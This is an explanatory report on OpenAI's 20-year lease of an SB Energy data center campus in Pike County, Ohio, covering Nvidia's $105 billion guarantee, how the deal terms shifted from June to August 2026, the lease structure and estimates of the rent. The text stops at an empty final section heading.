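# OpenAI's lease of a 10-gigawatt data center campus in Ohio, with Nvidia's backing

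## The companies, the site and the basic terms

On 17 August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed a 20-year lease on a data center campus yet to be built in Pike County, southern Ohio. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese group SoftBank, is to build and own the campus. The chipmaker Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the deal, up to $105 billion. The news outlet The Information had reported in June that the parties were in talks.

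OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts of capacity to be ready in 2028 and construction to finish in 2032, provided that permits, environmental reviews, financing and infrastructure are in place. Satellite images from 27 October to 10 November 2026 showed cleared land near the first two building footprints but no foundations, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article based largely on company filings. An early Axios article, *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, wrongly gives the lease term as 10 years and the location as central Ohio.

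### The parties

OpenAI, the tenant, has contracted for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus to train its models and serve its users. It is to start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. OpenAI also owns part of its landlord, SB Energy. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it and SoftBank were together investing $1 billion in SB Energy, and that it had signed a lease on a separate 1.2-gigawatt data center that SB Energy is developing in Texas.

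SB Energy, the landlord, is to build, own and operate the campus. It has never run a data center. According to Latitude Media (2026), an energy news outlet, SB Energy started in 2019 as a developer of renewable power and turned to data centers in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a firm that builds and operates them. SB Energy reported in its prospectus, the document a company files with regulators before selling shares to the public, that its operating assets in June 2026 were solar and battery projects in California and Texas totaling about 2.2 gigawatts. It also warned that it might not finish its data centers on time or at all. Every prospectus carries warnings of that kind, but SB Energy has not yet finished a data center.

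SoftBank owns a majority of SB Energy and has invested in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its biggest data center yet* noted in June, so it has an interest on both sides of the lease.

Nvidia designs the chips on which OpenAI is to run its models at the campus. According to Nvidia's announcement on the day of the signing (Nvidia, 2026), the campus will host only Nvidia's computing equipment. Nvidia also guarantees part of the obligations on the first 4.25 gigawatts, has an option to extend the guarantee to the remaining 3.75, and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

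The remaining parties supply land and electricity. SB Energy is developing the campus around a former uranium enrichment plant controlled by the US Department of Energy, which leases federal land there to an SB Energy affiliate, according to a department fact sheet (Department of Energy, 2026). The rest of the campus is on private land. AEP Ohio, the regional electric utility, is to build new high-voltage lines and substations for $4.2 billion. When it announced these investments in March, AEP Ohio (2026) said they still needed approval.

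Japan is to fund the main power plants as part of the $550 billion it has committed to invest in the United States under a trade agreement. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), $33.3 billion of Japanese money is to go toward 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation for the site. The US Department of Commerce and an arm of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state bank, will own the plants through a jointly owned entity.

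The funding and ownership of the power plants are the least settled part of the arrangement. SB Energy told federal permitting officials in a notice, *Portsmouth Data Center*, that the Commerce Department had already awarded the funding. But according to Cape Fear Advisors, the November version of SB Energy's prospectus states that the company only expects the funding, and that it has no agreement, binding or non-binding, with any government body on who will fund, build, own or operate the plants. The prospectus is the safer guide because a company is legally liable for misstatements in it. SB Energy does not expect to own or run the plants, which a separate SoftBank affiliate is developing. In the joint announcement in August, by contrast, SB Energy and SoftBank were to build at least 10 gigawatts of generation together.

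### Land, power and shell

A data center campus needs land and an electricity supply, which includes power plants, transmission lines and substations. Its buildings contain the wiring that distributes the power and the equipment that carries away heat. Nvidia and others in the industry call all of this "land, power and shell". The computing equipment is separate and consists of servers, the AI chips inside them and the network that connects them. For the Ohio campus, a draft agreement that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November allows up to 17 buildings.

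The "shell" that SB Energy is to deliver includes more than bare walls. The company's work extends as far as the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, and its customers supply the servers and chips, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of the November prospectus.

Different companies usually pay for different layers, and PORTS-Pike departs from the usual pattern mainly in the electricity supply.

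| Layer | Who usually pays | Who is to pay at PORTS-Pike |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | Power companies, which recover the cost from electricity buyers | Japan, for the 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants (planned) |
| Transmission lines and substations | The utility, which recovers the cost from its ratepayers, the homes and businesses on its grid | SB Energy, for lines that AEP Ohio builds |
| Land and buildings | A large cloud company for its own use, or a developer that earns the money back in rent | SB Energy, which earns the money back in rent from OpenAI |
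| Servers, chips and networking | The company that runs the computers | OpenAI, with equipment from Nvidia |

The layers also have very different lifespans. A building and its grid connection can last for decades, while a buyer of AI chips may want to replace them after a few years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, based his case for the deal on this difference in an essay, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. He estimates that filling the first 4.25 gigawatts once takes about 1.5 million Nvidia processors and brings the company $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and that the same buildings could take several such generations over 20 years. This is a seller's forecast and assumes that OpenAI or a later tenant can afford to keep buying, but it explains why Nvidia would care who secures the site.

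### Gigawatts and IT-gigawatts

Developers describe the size of a data center by its electric power, because power limits how many chips it can run. A gigawatt is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts. According to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026), one gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 homes at any given moment. At that rate, ten gigawatts would supply about 7.5 million homes.

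Some of that power never reaches a chip because it is used for cooling or lost in the electrical equipment. An IT-gigawatt is a gigawatt available to the computing equipment after this overhead. In the August announcement, Nvidia gave the figures for PORTS-Pike as at least 10 gigawatts of new generation for 8 IT-gigawatts of computing.

This is why sources give two sizes for the project. The Department of Energy calls it a 10-gigawatt data center, while *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, Reuters) gives its capacity as up to 8 gigawatts. SB Energy's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, use both figures in *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), which describes a 10-gigawatt data center with OpenAI as the customer for 8 IT-gigawatts. Cape Fear Advisors puts the exact amount under contract at 8,024 megawatts. Nvidia's initial guarantee, also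 measured in IT-gigawatts, covers a little over half of that.

The same developer, SB Energy, has a much smaller data center project in Austin, Texas, which is to have 70 megawatts of utility capacity for 50 megawatts of computing, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that advised on the project's financing. That is 1.4 watts of supply for each watt of computing, compared with 1.25 at PORTS-Pike.

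Overhead may not explain the whole 2-gigawatt difference in Ohio. Baxtel's *SB Energy*, an industry directory entry, puts the campus's total draw at 1.04 times its computing load, which would leave only about 0.3 gigawatts for cooling and losses. That ratio deserves little weight, because it is very low and the directory gives no source for it. But power plants need spare capacity, since some will always be down for maintenance, and SB Energy has committed to making any excess generation available to the public grid.

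### Owning, leasing and renting

An AI company that needs computing power can own a data center, lease one, or rent computing from a cloud company. An owner raises the money for the buildings and machines and bears the loss if they turn out to be worth less than they cost. A tenant rents the buildings from a landlord for a long period and installs its own machines. A cloud customer pays to use the cloud company's buildings and machines, often under contracts much shorter than the life of a building.

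OpenAI is leasing the PORTS-Pike campus, so it does not have to raise the money for all 17 buildings before the first one opens. It also has more control over the machines than a cloud customer would, although they must be Nvidia's. In exchange, it takes on a fixed 20-year commitment, even though nobody can forecast the industry's demand even 10 years ahead.

SB Energy, the landlord, has to spend money well before it collects rent. A developer must acquire land, order transformers, build substations and put up buildings long before anyone can install a rack of chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. Most developers borrow much of the money, and the lender expects the rent to repay the loan. SB Energy has little other income to offer. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $138.7 million, while its backlog, the revenue it expects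 from signed contracts but has not yet earned, was $439 billion, nearly all of it from data centers.

### Why a lender cares about the tenant

The lease's value to a lender therefore depends on whether OpenAI will still be paying rent in the 2040s. Lenders judge this partly by credit ratings, which agencies such as Moody's and S&P assign according to how likely a borrower is to repay. The higher ratings are called "investment grade". Borrowers with lower ratings, or none, pay more interest and have fewer lenders to choose from, because many insurers and pension funds limit how much risky debt they hold. On a $10 billion loan, one extra percentage point of interest costs $100 million a year.

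The largest cloud companies can pay for sites themselves or sign leases that lenders readily accept. Huang writes in his essay that many of the companies developing the most advanced AI models lack the financial record and investment-grade borrowing capacity that a commitment over decades requires, even if their revenue is growing fast. Huang wants to sell chips to those companies, but outside analysts see the same obstacle. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* argues that lenders know how to assess land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years but find the tenant harder to judge.

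Lenders also consider what the buildings would earn without the tenant. The owner of an ordinary office block can find new occupants one floor at a time, but few companies could use as much computing as a campus of several gigawatts in rural Ohio would provide. If OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen, those companies would probably be cutting back too. Huang says Nvidia's equipment is so widely used that another tenant could take over the capacity. That is plausible if only OpenAI is in trouble, but much less so in a general slump.

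A guarantee is a third party's promise to pay if the main debtor does not. It helps a tenant with weak credit because the landlord can also rely on the guarantor's finances. When a parent co-signs a student's apartment lease, for example, the student still owes the rent, and the parent pays only if the student stops paying. Nvidia is the co-signer at PORTS-Pike, for a limited part of what OpenAI owes. In its prospectus, excerpted in Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*, SB Energy calls Nvidia a "residual value guarantor", meaning that Nvidia makes up a shortfall, within limits, if the property proves to be worth less than a set minimum after its tenant fails. The $105 billion is the most that Nvidia could owe under its initial guarantees, not the budget for building the campus. Nvidia will owe nothing if OpenAI pays its rent for 20 years.

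OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia does not extend its guarantee to the second half of the campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors, citing the prospectus, reported that SB Energy may also terminate leases if the required credit support is not provided by the deadlines.

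## From the June report to the August contract

The parties signed ten weeks after the press first reported their talks. OpenAI's terms barely changed in that time, but Nvidia went from discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for the whole campus in late July to agreeing in August to guarantee at most $105 billion for a little over half of it.

### What The Information reported in June

On Tuesday 9 June, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating a 20-year lease on a proposed 10-gigawatt campus on federal land, citing two people with direct knowledge of the talks. Dey (2026) summarized the report for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports*. SB Energy would develop the campus. OpenAI would control the equipment and would start paying once the facility was operating. The campus, including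 its computers, could cost at least $500 billion at current prices for chips, labor, power and other inputs.

Under the June terms, Nvidia would have supplied hardware and guaranteed both OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's financing. The financing guarantee would have required Nvidia to pay if SB Energy, the developer, could not repay its lenders. That could have happened even if OpenAI paid its rent, for example if construction ran far over budget.

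The Decoder added that the first phase would be 800 megawatts, due by 2028, and that the plans could still change. It noted that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the day before the report appeared. Neither summary gives a dollar amount for Nvidia's guarantee.

Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI and Nvidia did not immediately respond to its requests for comment, which it sent outside business hours. At the time, the terms came only from two unnamed sources cited by one outlet. Their account largely matched the contract, which has the same lease length and first phase and much the same rule on when payments start.

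Some details changed as other outlets repeated the story. Bisnow's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks For $500B Data Center Campus On Federal Land* gave a price "approaching $500B", and Oladimeji (2026), in *OpenAI in Early Talks for 10GW Data Center Lease in Ohio*, gave "up to $500 billion". Both turned The Information's minimum into a maximum. Oladimeji's article, on the data center directory Baxtel, also has "early talks" in its headline but "advanced talks" in its first sentence.

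### SoftBank's part

SB Energy, the project's developer, is a SoftBank subsidiary. In June, The Information named only Nvidia as a possible guarantor. Bisnow called SB Energy "SoftBank-backed", and Oladimeji described the project as backed by SoftBank Group. Neither description is false, but both make SoftBank sound like an outside investor or a possible backer like Nvidia.

SoftBank was also involved in the project well before OpenAI's talks became public. On 20 March the Department of Energy announced a partnership with SoftBank and AEP Ohio to redevelop the site. SB Energy, which the department identified as a SoftBank Group company, was to build 10 gigawatts of generation there for a new 10-gigawatt data center. Representatives of SB Energy and SoftBank attended the groundbreaking that day, according to the department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth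 Site* (2026). The business news site Quartz reported that SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, broke ground with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Energy Secretary Chris Wright.

The location, the planned size and SoftBank's involvement had therefore been public for 11 weeks when The Information published its report in June. The prospective tenant and guarantor were new. OpenAI had invested in the developer, SB Energy, in January and had also made it a preferred developer for Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Weighs $250 Billion OpenAI Backstop for Ohio Data Center* (2026).

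### July: $250 billion and three rivals

On 26 July, The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion for the campus. Reuters again could not verify the account.

Under the reported terms, summarized in GovConWire's *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, Nvidia would support a set of financing vehicles covering both the construction debt and the lease. Constantin (2026) explained in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that OpenAI had yet to make a profit, and that the guarantee would let lenders price the debt on Nvidia's credit rather than OpenAI's. The parties had not settled the terms, and the deal could still have collapsed.

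The $250 billion did not include chips. Nvidia was separately discussing financing for OpenAI's chip purchases, which the Journal said could reach $350 billion. eWeek warned against adding the two figures and calling the result a $600 billion investment. A guarantor pays only if the party it backs fails to pay, while equipment financing is a separate obligation. Neither Nvidia nor OpenAI mentioned chip financing when they announced the August deal.

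According to eWeek, the companies had not disclosed how long the guarantee would last, what would trigger a payment, what Nvidia would receive in return or the most it could owe. The $250 billion might have been a legal maximum or the approximate amount of rent and debt that Nvidia would support. That uncertainty limits any comparison with the $105 billion in the contract, which is a maximum.

OpenAI had been in advanced discussions about the site for several weeks, but Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had each recently approached Commerce Secretary Lutnick about it, according to GovConWire's summary of the Journal's report. They went to Lutnick because the US government controlled the planned electricity supply and he was helping to decide which company would get it. Approaching him falls well short of making an offer, and the coverage does not describe what any of the three proposed.

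Still, OpenAI had not yet secured the site in late July. Unlike Microsoft and Google, it was not rich enough to lease a campus on its own credit, so Nvidia's support probably helped it compete with them for the site as well as satisfy SB Energy's lenders. Three weeks later, OpenAI contracted for all of the roughly 8 IT-gigawatts planned at the campus.

### August: the last four days

The final terms began to emerge on Friday 14 August, when the Journal reported that Nvidia would initially guarantee less than $120 billion and had changed its plans after investors raised concerns about its exposure to risk. According to Reuters' *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee for Ohio OpenAI data center, WSJ reports* (2026), the guarantee would cover only the first phase, while OpenAI was still discussing a binding lease on the full 10 gigawatts.

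"First phase" no longer meant the 800 megawatts due in 2028, as it had in June. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* reports that Nvidia would support half of the 10-gigawatt project and decide about the rest later.

On Saturday The Information reported that Nvidia might also invest up to $3 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia would invest half when the parties signed the Ohio deal and half when SB Energy went public, according to Reuters' *Nvidia eyes investing US$3 billion in SB Energy*. SB Energy hoped to raise at least $5 billion from the offering, possibly as early as September. The same report put Nvidia's credit support at around $100 billion. Reuters could not verify this report either.

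The Information repeated the figure of roughly $100 billion on Sunday, in a briefing listed alongside its *Nvidia Juggles Mixed Messages on Chip Longevity* (2026). The Information reported the finished deal at 7:01 a.m. Pacific time on Monday.

On Monday 17 August, Nvidia disclosed the exact terms in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In several contracts with SB Energy, it guaranteed the residual value of buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026), which quotes the filing. Nvidia capped its total obligation under this initial commitment at $105 billion.

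Nvidia's investment in SB Energy was $1.5 billion, the half that The Information had said was due at signing. In the joint announcement, Nvidia said it would invest the money "now" and did not promise a second payment.

### The June report and the signed deal

The table compares the terms reported in June, as Dey and The Decoder summarized them, with those in the companies' August announcements and Nvidia's filing.

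| Term | June report | Signed deal |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10 GW | About 8 IT-GW, with at least 10 GW of new generation |
| Lease length | 20 years | 20 years |
| Start date | First 800 MW in 2028 | First 800 MW in 2028; construction to finish in 2032 |
| Start of payments | When operations begin | As finished capacity becomes available |
| What Nvidia guarantees | OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's financing; amount not given | Part of the lease and power payments, and a minimum value for finished buildings; at most $105 billion |
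| How much of the site the guarantee covers | No limit reported | First 4.25 IT-GW, with an option on the remaining 3.75 |
| Chip exclusivity | Nvidia to supply hardware; no exclusivity reported | Nvidia is the exclusive supplier |
| Nvidia's equity stake | None reported | $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy |

The campus did not shrink between June and August; the two capacity figures describe the same project in different units.

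Nvidia improved its position considerably between July and August. On 29 July, eWeek noted that nobody had announced an equipment commitment for the site and that supporting the project could improve Nvidia's chances of supplying the equipment. By 17 August, Nvidia had exclusivity and a stake in the landlord, in return for a guarantee less than half the size of the one discussed in July. OpenAI still got the 20-year lease on the whole campus that it had been negotiating since at least June.

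### Conflicting accounts of the signed terms

Axios gives the lease term as 10 years, which is almost certainly a mistake, since Nvidia and OpenAI both announced 20 years, as The Information had reported in June. Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that the lease runs for "as long as 20 years", which is compatible with the companies' announcements if OpenAI has some right to leave early. OpenAI appears to have such a right, since The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* reports that Nvidia's guarantee lapses if OpenAI ends a lease on its own terms.

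Sources also differ on how much of the campus Nvidia supports. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* gives the first 5 gigawatts, while the companies give 4.25 IT-gigawatts. Most of the difference comes from the unit, since 4.25 IT-gigawatts of computing needs about 5.3 gigawatts of generation at the campus's planned ratio. Kanchwala's figure is therefore a reasonable approximation of the same half of the campus.

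The disagreement over exclusivity is harder to resolve. Nvidia and OpenAI both announced that the campus would host only Nvidia's computing equipment, and neither limited this to part of the site. Hong says the exclusivity covers only the initial phase, and The Next Web, drawing on the Journal's reporting, says it covers only the first half. The companies' statements are stronger evidence, but a press release can omit a condition in the contract. The difference would matter if Nvidia declined to extend its guarantee, because OpenAI might then want to install another supplier's chips in the second half.

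Quartz made a smaller error in July when it called the Ohio campus the first data center OpenAI would lease directly. OpenAI had announced in January a lease on SB Energy's site in Texas.

### Why the guarantee shrank

Roughly four-fifths of the fall from $250 billion to $105 billion comes from covering less of the campus. Spread evenly over 8 IT-gigawatts, the July figure is about $31 billion per IT-gigawatt. At that rate, a guarantee for 4.25 IT-gigawatts would have been about $133 billion, which accounts for about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction.

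The other $28 billion comes from a drop in the amount per IT-gigawatt, from about $31 billion to about $25 billion. This part of the calculation is less certain, because the July figure was approximate and may not have been a maximum. But the Journal's figure of 14 August fits the same pattern. Half of $250 billion is $125 billion, so Nvidia's decision to cover half the site largely explains a guarantee of just under $120 billion.

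Nvidia postponed a large part of the July commitment but may still restore much of it by using its option on the remaining 3.75 IT-gigawatts. At the same rate, that would add about $93 billion and bring the total to nearly $200 billion. These figures are only illustrative because Nvidia has not published a price for the extension.

Nvidia also appears to have changed what it was guaranteeing, which The Next Web argues matters more than the smaller total. In July the guarantee was to cover the lease and the construction debt. The signed version supports a minimum value for each finished building, and SB Energy must try to find a new tenant or a buyer before Nvidia makes up any shortfall. If SB Energy ran out of money with a building half finished, Nvidia would owe nothing on that building under the signed guarantee, whereas a guarantee of construction debt could have left it with a large bill.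 Nvidia is therefore less likely to have to pay.

Nvidia told reporters that its guarantee covers part of the lease and power payments as well as the value of the buildings, according to Rooprai and Bautzer. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's next quarterly report, also lists power and transmission costs as covered. The Next Web therefore overstates the change when it writes that the guarantee covers the worth of the buildings and "not what OpenAI owes".

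The draft terms from July are not public, so it is also unclear when or how much Nvidia's offer changed, if it changed at all. Nvidia may have rewritten the offer in August, or it may have planned all along to guarantee the buildings' value, and the Journal's sources loosely described that as support for the lease and debt.

The Journal's sources attributed the reduction to investor concern. Nvidia's share price had dropped after the July report, and The Next Web points out that nothing about the campus changed in the following three weeks. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on unnamed sources, and Nvidia did not respond when Reuters and Fortune asked for comment. Nvidia had retreated from a large commitment to OpenAI before. In September 2025 the two companies announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, but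 The Next Web reports that the plan stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts.

The construction schedule made the reduction easier to accept. SB Energy expects to deliver only 800 megawatts in 2028, and everything after that depends on new power plants and transmission lines. In August 2026, it could start on the first buildings without a guarantee for the last ones. But OpenAI did not reduce its own commitment to match, so the remaining 3.75 IT-gigawatts were leased without a guarantor at signing.

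## What OpenAI leases and what it must pay

The companies announced a single 20-year lease, but OpenAI signed 17 separate leases for the campus in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026). Each lease probably covers one building, since Pike County's draft agreement with SB Energy allows up to 17 buildings. The capacity figures are consistent with this. The 8,024 megawatts under contract average 472 megawatts per building, and the nine construction phases Nvidia is guaranteeing, which total about 4.25 IT-gigawatts, also average 472 megawatts each. At that size, the other eight buildings would total 3.78 IT-gigawatts, the amount SiliconANGLE gives for Nvidia's option.

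Separate leases make it easier for SB Energy to borrow for one building at a time. The county assumes in its draft that SB Energy will do this, since some of the proposed payments fall due when construction financing closes for particular buildings. A lender to one building then has little reason to worry about cost overruns at another, but it is still exposed to OpenAI, because the rent on all 17 buildings depends on OpenAI.

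### From construction to the first payment

Much of what is public about the leases comes from a template that Nvidia attached to its quarterly report in August. The template is for the guarantee that Nvidia signs for each lease. Nvidia blacked out many of the amounts and some whole clauses, but the remaining text describes how a lease works.

Each lease has its own landlord, a company that SB Energy controls. The landlord constructs the building to the specifications in an exhibit called the work letter. The building must then meet completion conditions, which the template calls "RFS Conditions", probably short for "ready for service". OpenAI starts paying when it can use the finished capacity.

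Each building has its own 20-year lease with its own commencement date. If construction keeps to schedule, the first leases will run from 2028 to 2048 and the last from 2032 to 2052. OpenAI's commitment to the campus would then last about 24 years, with fewer buildings under lease at the beginning and end.

The 800 megawatts due in 2028 would fill one 472-megawatt building and about 70 percent of another. Either the second building will open in stages, or the 800 megawatts refers to the electricity available by then and not to computing capacity.

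OpenAI may owe something even on a building that SB Energy never finishes. The template defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment", which, judging by its name, is due when a lease ends before the building is complete. The public version doesn't show the amount or who would owe it. OpenAI's statement that it pays only for completed capacity is probably accurate for rent but may not cover every payment under the leases.

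### What OpenAI controls

OpenAI can use the buildings and decide what to run on the computers inside them. It does not own the land, the buildings or the electrical and cooling systems, and SB Energy will operate the site.

OpenAI may not own all of the computers either. The template allows for Nvidia-owned equipment in the buildings and gives Nvidia the right to enter them and to inspect, repossess and sell that equipment. The landlord gives up any claim to it. OpenAI and Nvidia would need such a clause if OpenAI rented some of its chips from Nvidia. The two companies were reportedly discussing chip financing in July but have not announced any.

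Under the template, a guaranteed building must use Nvidia's computing technology for at least 20 years from the start of its lease, and Nvidia describes the site's exclusivity as "subject to limited exceptions". Because this requirement is part of each building's guarantee, any similar requirement for the eight buildings without a guarantee would have to come from another contract. This may be why news reports differed on how much of the campus is exclusive to Nvidia.

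OpenAI and SB Energy also need Nvidia's written consent to amend a guaranteed lease, including its rent or schedule. Nvidia has good reason to insist on this because its liability depends on the lease terms.

An affiliate of the landlord, rather than OpenAI, is to buy the power for each building and commit to the transmission upgrades the building needs. OpenAI then owes power payments as well as rent.

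### Who stands behind the tenant

A company often signs a lease through a subsidiary with few assets. If the subsidiary stops paying, the landlord may have nothing to collect, so landlords ask the parent company to promise payment too.

OpenAI's parent company has also guaranteed the leases that Nvidia backs. Under the template, the "Tenant Parent" guarantees all of the tenant's obligations. Nvidia blacked out the parent's name, but its quarterly report identifies the customer as an affiliate of OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's main for-profit company. The parent's guarantee is broader than Nvidia's, which covers only defined costs up to a maximum amount. But it would be worth much less if the tenant became insolvent, which is what lenders fear most, because the parent would probably be insolvent too.

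The landlord also holds a security deposit of undisclosed size, which it must use for unpaid costs before it asks Nvidia to cover them. As long as Nvidia keeps up certain payments, the landlord can enforce the guarantee only if it also pursues OpenAI's parent and any insurance for lost rent. Nvidia can then choose among several remedies, such as taking over the lease, before it has to cover a loss in the building's value.

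SB Energy insisted on Nvidia's support from the start. Under the template, the landlord agrees to sign a lease "if and only if" Nvidia signs the guarantee. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI must find a replacement guarantor for the other eight buildings if Nvidia does not use its option.

Finding another guarantor could be difficult. Few companies can guarantee tens of billions of dollars and have a reason to do so, and Nvidia's main reason, selling chips, would not apply to a bank or an insurer. But the replacement may not have to be another technology company. Nvidia's guarantee on a building ends if OpenAI provides a bank guarantee, a letter of credit or a surety bond (an insurer's promise to pay) from an institution with a high enough credit rating. It also ends if OpenAI or its tenant company reaches a specified credit rating. SB Energy would presumably accept the same substitutes for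 the second half of the campus. OpenAI may have a public listing and a credit rating by the time SB Energy needs to finance those buildings.

OpenAI could lose the second half of the campus even though it has signed leases, because SB Energy may terminate any that still lack a guarantor at the deadline.

### Ending a lease early

The leases also give OpenAI termination rights and other remedies tied to milestones, according to Cape Fear Advisors' report on the November version of the prospectus. Some of the milestones concern water connections. The dates and the length of any grace periods are not public, so it is unclear how late a building would have to be before OpenAI could cancel.

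These rights make the commitment more flexible during construction. There is no sign of a similar exit after a building opens, when the large payments start. OpenAI's announcement does not mention an option to renew after 20 years.

### Estimating the rent

OpenAI and SB Energy have not announced the rent, but SB Energy's $439 billion backlog gives a rough idea of it. Data centers account for $430 billion of that backlog, according to Latitude Media (2026). Quartr's summary of the November prospectus shows that those data center contracts cover 8.8 IT-gigawatts at three sites: 8.0 at PORTS-Pike; 0.753 in Milam County, Texas; and 0.05 at the Cosmos campus in Austin.

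The tenant at Cosmos is an affiliate of SoftBank, although SiliconANGLE describes all three projects as OpenAI's. *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Haaland, 2026) quotes the prospectus, which puts the expected rent at Cosmos at about $2.5 billion over 15 years. Subtracting that amount from the total for all three leaves the rent for OpenAI's two sites.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
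|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's share of the data center backlog | $430 billion − $2.5 billion | $427.5 billion |
| OpenAI's contracted capacity | 8.024 + 0.753 | 8.777 IT-GW |
| Rent per IT-gigawatt over the whole lease | $427.5 billion ÷ 8.777 | $48.7 billion |
| Rent per IT-gigawatt per year | $48.7 billion ÷ 20 | about $2.4 billion |

At that rate, the first 800 megawatts in Ohio would cost OpenAI about $2 billion a year. The full campus would cost nearly $20 billion a year, or about $390 billion over 20 years. Nvidia's $105 billion cap is about half the $207 billion in rent on the nine buildings it supports.

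The calculation assumes that the Texas lease also lasts 20 years and costs the same per gigawatt. Neither assumption matters much, because Ohio accounts for more than 90 percent of the capacity. If the Texas lease lasts 15 years, the Ohio estimate rises to about $2.5 billion. If OpenAI pays about $3.3 billion per gigawatt a year in Milam County, as SoftBank does at Cosmos, the Ohio estimate falls to about $2.35 billion.

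The backlog figure is less certain because it depends on management's estimates and assumes that SB Energy finishes every building, including the eight without a guarantor. SB Energy may still revise it, since regulators have not yet declared the prospectus effective. The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the share sale might be delayed into 2027.

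An average also doesn't show the timing of the payments. If the rent rises by 2 percent a year, for example, it would start at about $2 billion per IT-gigawatt and end at about $2.9 billion. SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy its shares later on terms fixed in advance. It will record their cost as a reduction in lease revenue, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026), so they are in effect a rent discount. However, w.media links the warrants to the Texas lease, and their value of $5.5 billion is only about 1 percent of the backlog.

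Still, the estimate is plausible given the cost of construction. SB Energy expects to spend $173 billion on the data centers in its backlog, or about $20 billion per IT-gigawatt. A rent of $2.4 billion would return about 12 percent of that $20 billion each year, before interest and operating costs. If the backlog also includes electricity charges that SB Energy passes on, the rent for the buildings alone is lower.

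### What the rent leaves out

The largest omission is the computing equipment. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb puts physical and electrical infrastructure at 30 to 50 percent of a data center's total capital cost, which leaves at least half for servers, chips and networking.

In Ohio the equipment could cost several times as much as the rent. Huang's estimate of Nvidia's revenue from filling the guaranteed buildings once works out to $35 billion to $47 billion per IT-gigawatt. If OpenAI replaced the equipment every five years at the same price, it would spend $7 billion to $9 billion per IT-gigawatt per year, roughly three to four times the estimated rent. The five-year interval is an assumption, and OpenAI might keep its chips longer, but even with a ten-year interval the equipment would cost more than the rent.

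OpenAI also has to pay the staff who run its systems, and it may owe taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. SB Energy's lease in Austin is "triple-net", according to Milbank, meaning the tenant pays those three costs. The Ohio leases may be triple-net too, but the Austin lease is with a different tenant.

OpenAI plans to pay from revenue, cash flow and money raised from investors. Whether these will be enough also depends on its other computing contracts.

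### What a delay would cost each side

OpenAI pays no rent on a late building, but it would have to find computing capacity elsewhere, possibly at a higher price, or do without. It could also be left with chips and nowhere to install them. At Huang's prices, the equipment for one building would cost roughly $17 billion to $22 billion. OpenAI could avoid some of that loss by delaying its orders or sending the chips to another site.

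A delay would hurt SB Energy more directly, because it borrows to build and interest accumulates while no rent comes in. At the estimated rate, each month of delay on a single building would postpone about $96 million in rent. That rent would not be lost, because the 20-year term begins only when that building's lease does. But a long enough delay could let OpenAI cancel, leaving SB Energy with a partly built data center and no tenant.

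Some causes of delay are outside SB Energy's control. The prospectus, as quoted by Latitude Media, leaves the gas plants' permits to "the developer and owner of such facilities". The completion conditions are not public, but they very likely require a working power supply, since OpenAI could not use a building without one. If so, SB Energy could finish a building on time and still collect no rent because someone else's power plant was late.

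OpenAI made the project conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. These conditions affect the first 800 megawatts much less, since they are to rely largely on AEP's existing grid. The other 90 percent of the campus depends on gas plants that SB Energy still described in November as "not yet financed or constructed", according to Cape Fear Advisors.

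## How Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee works

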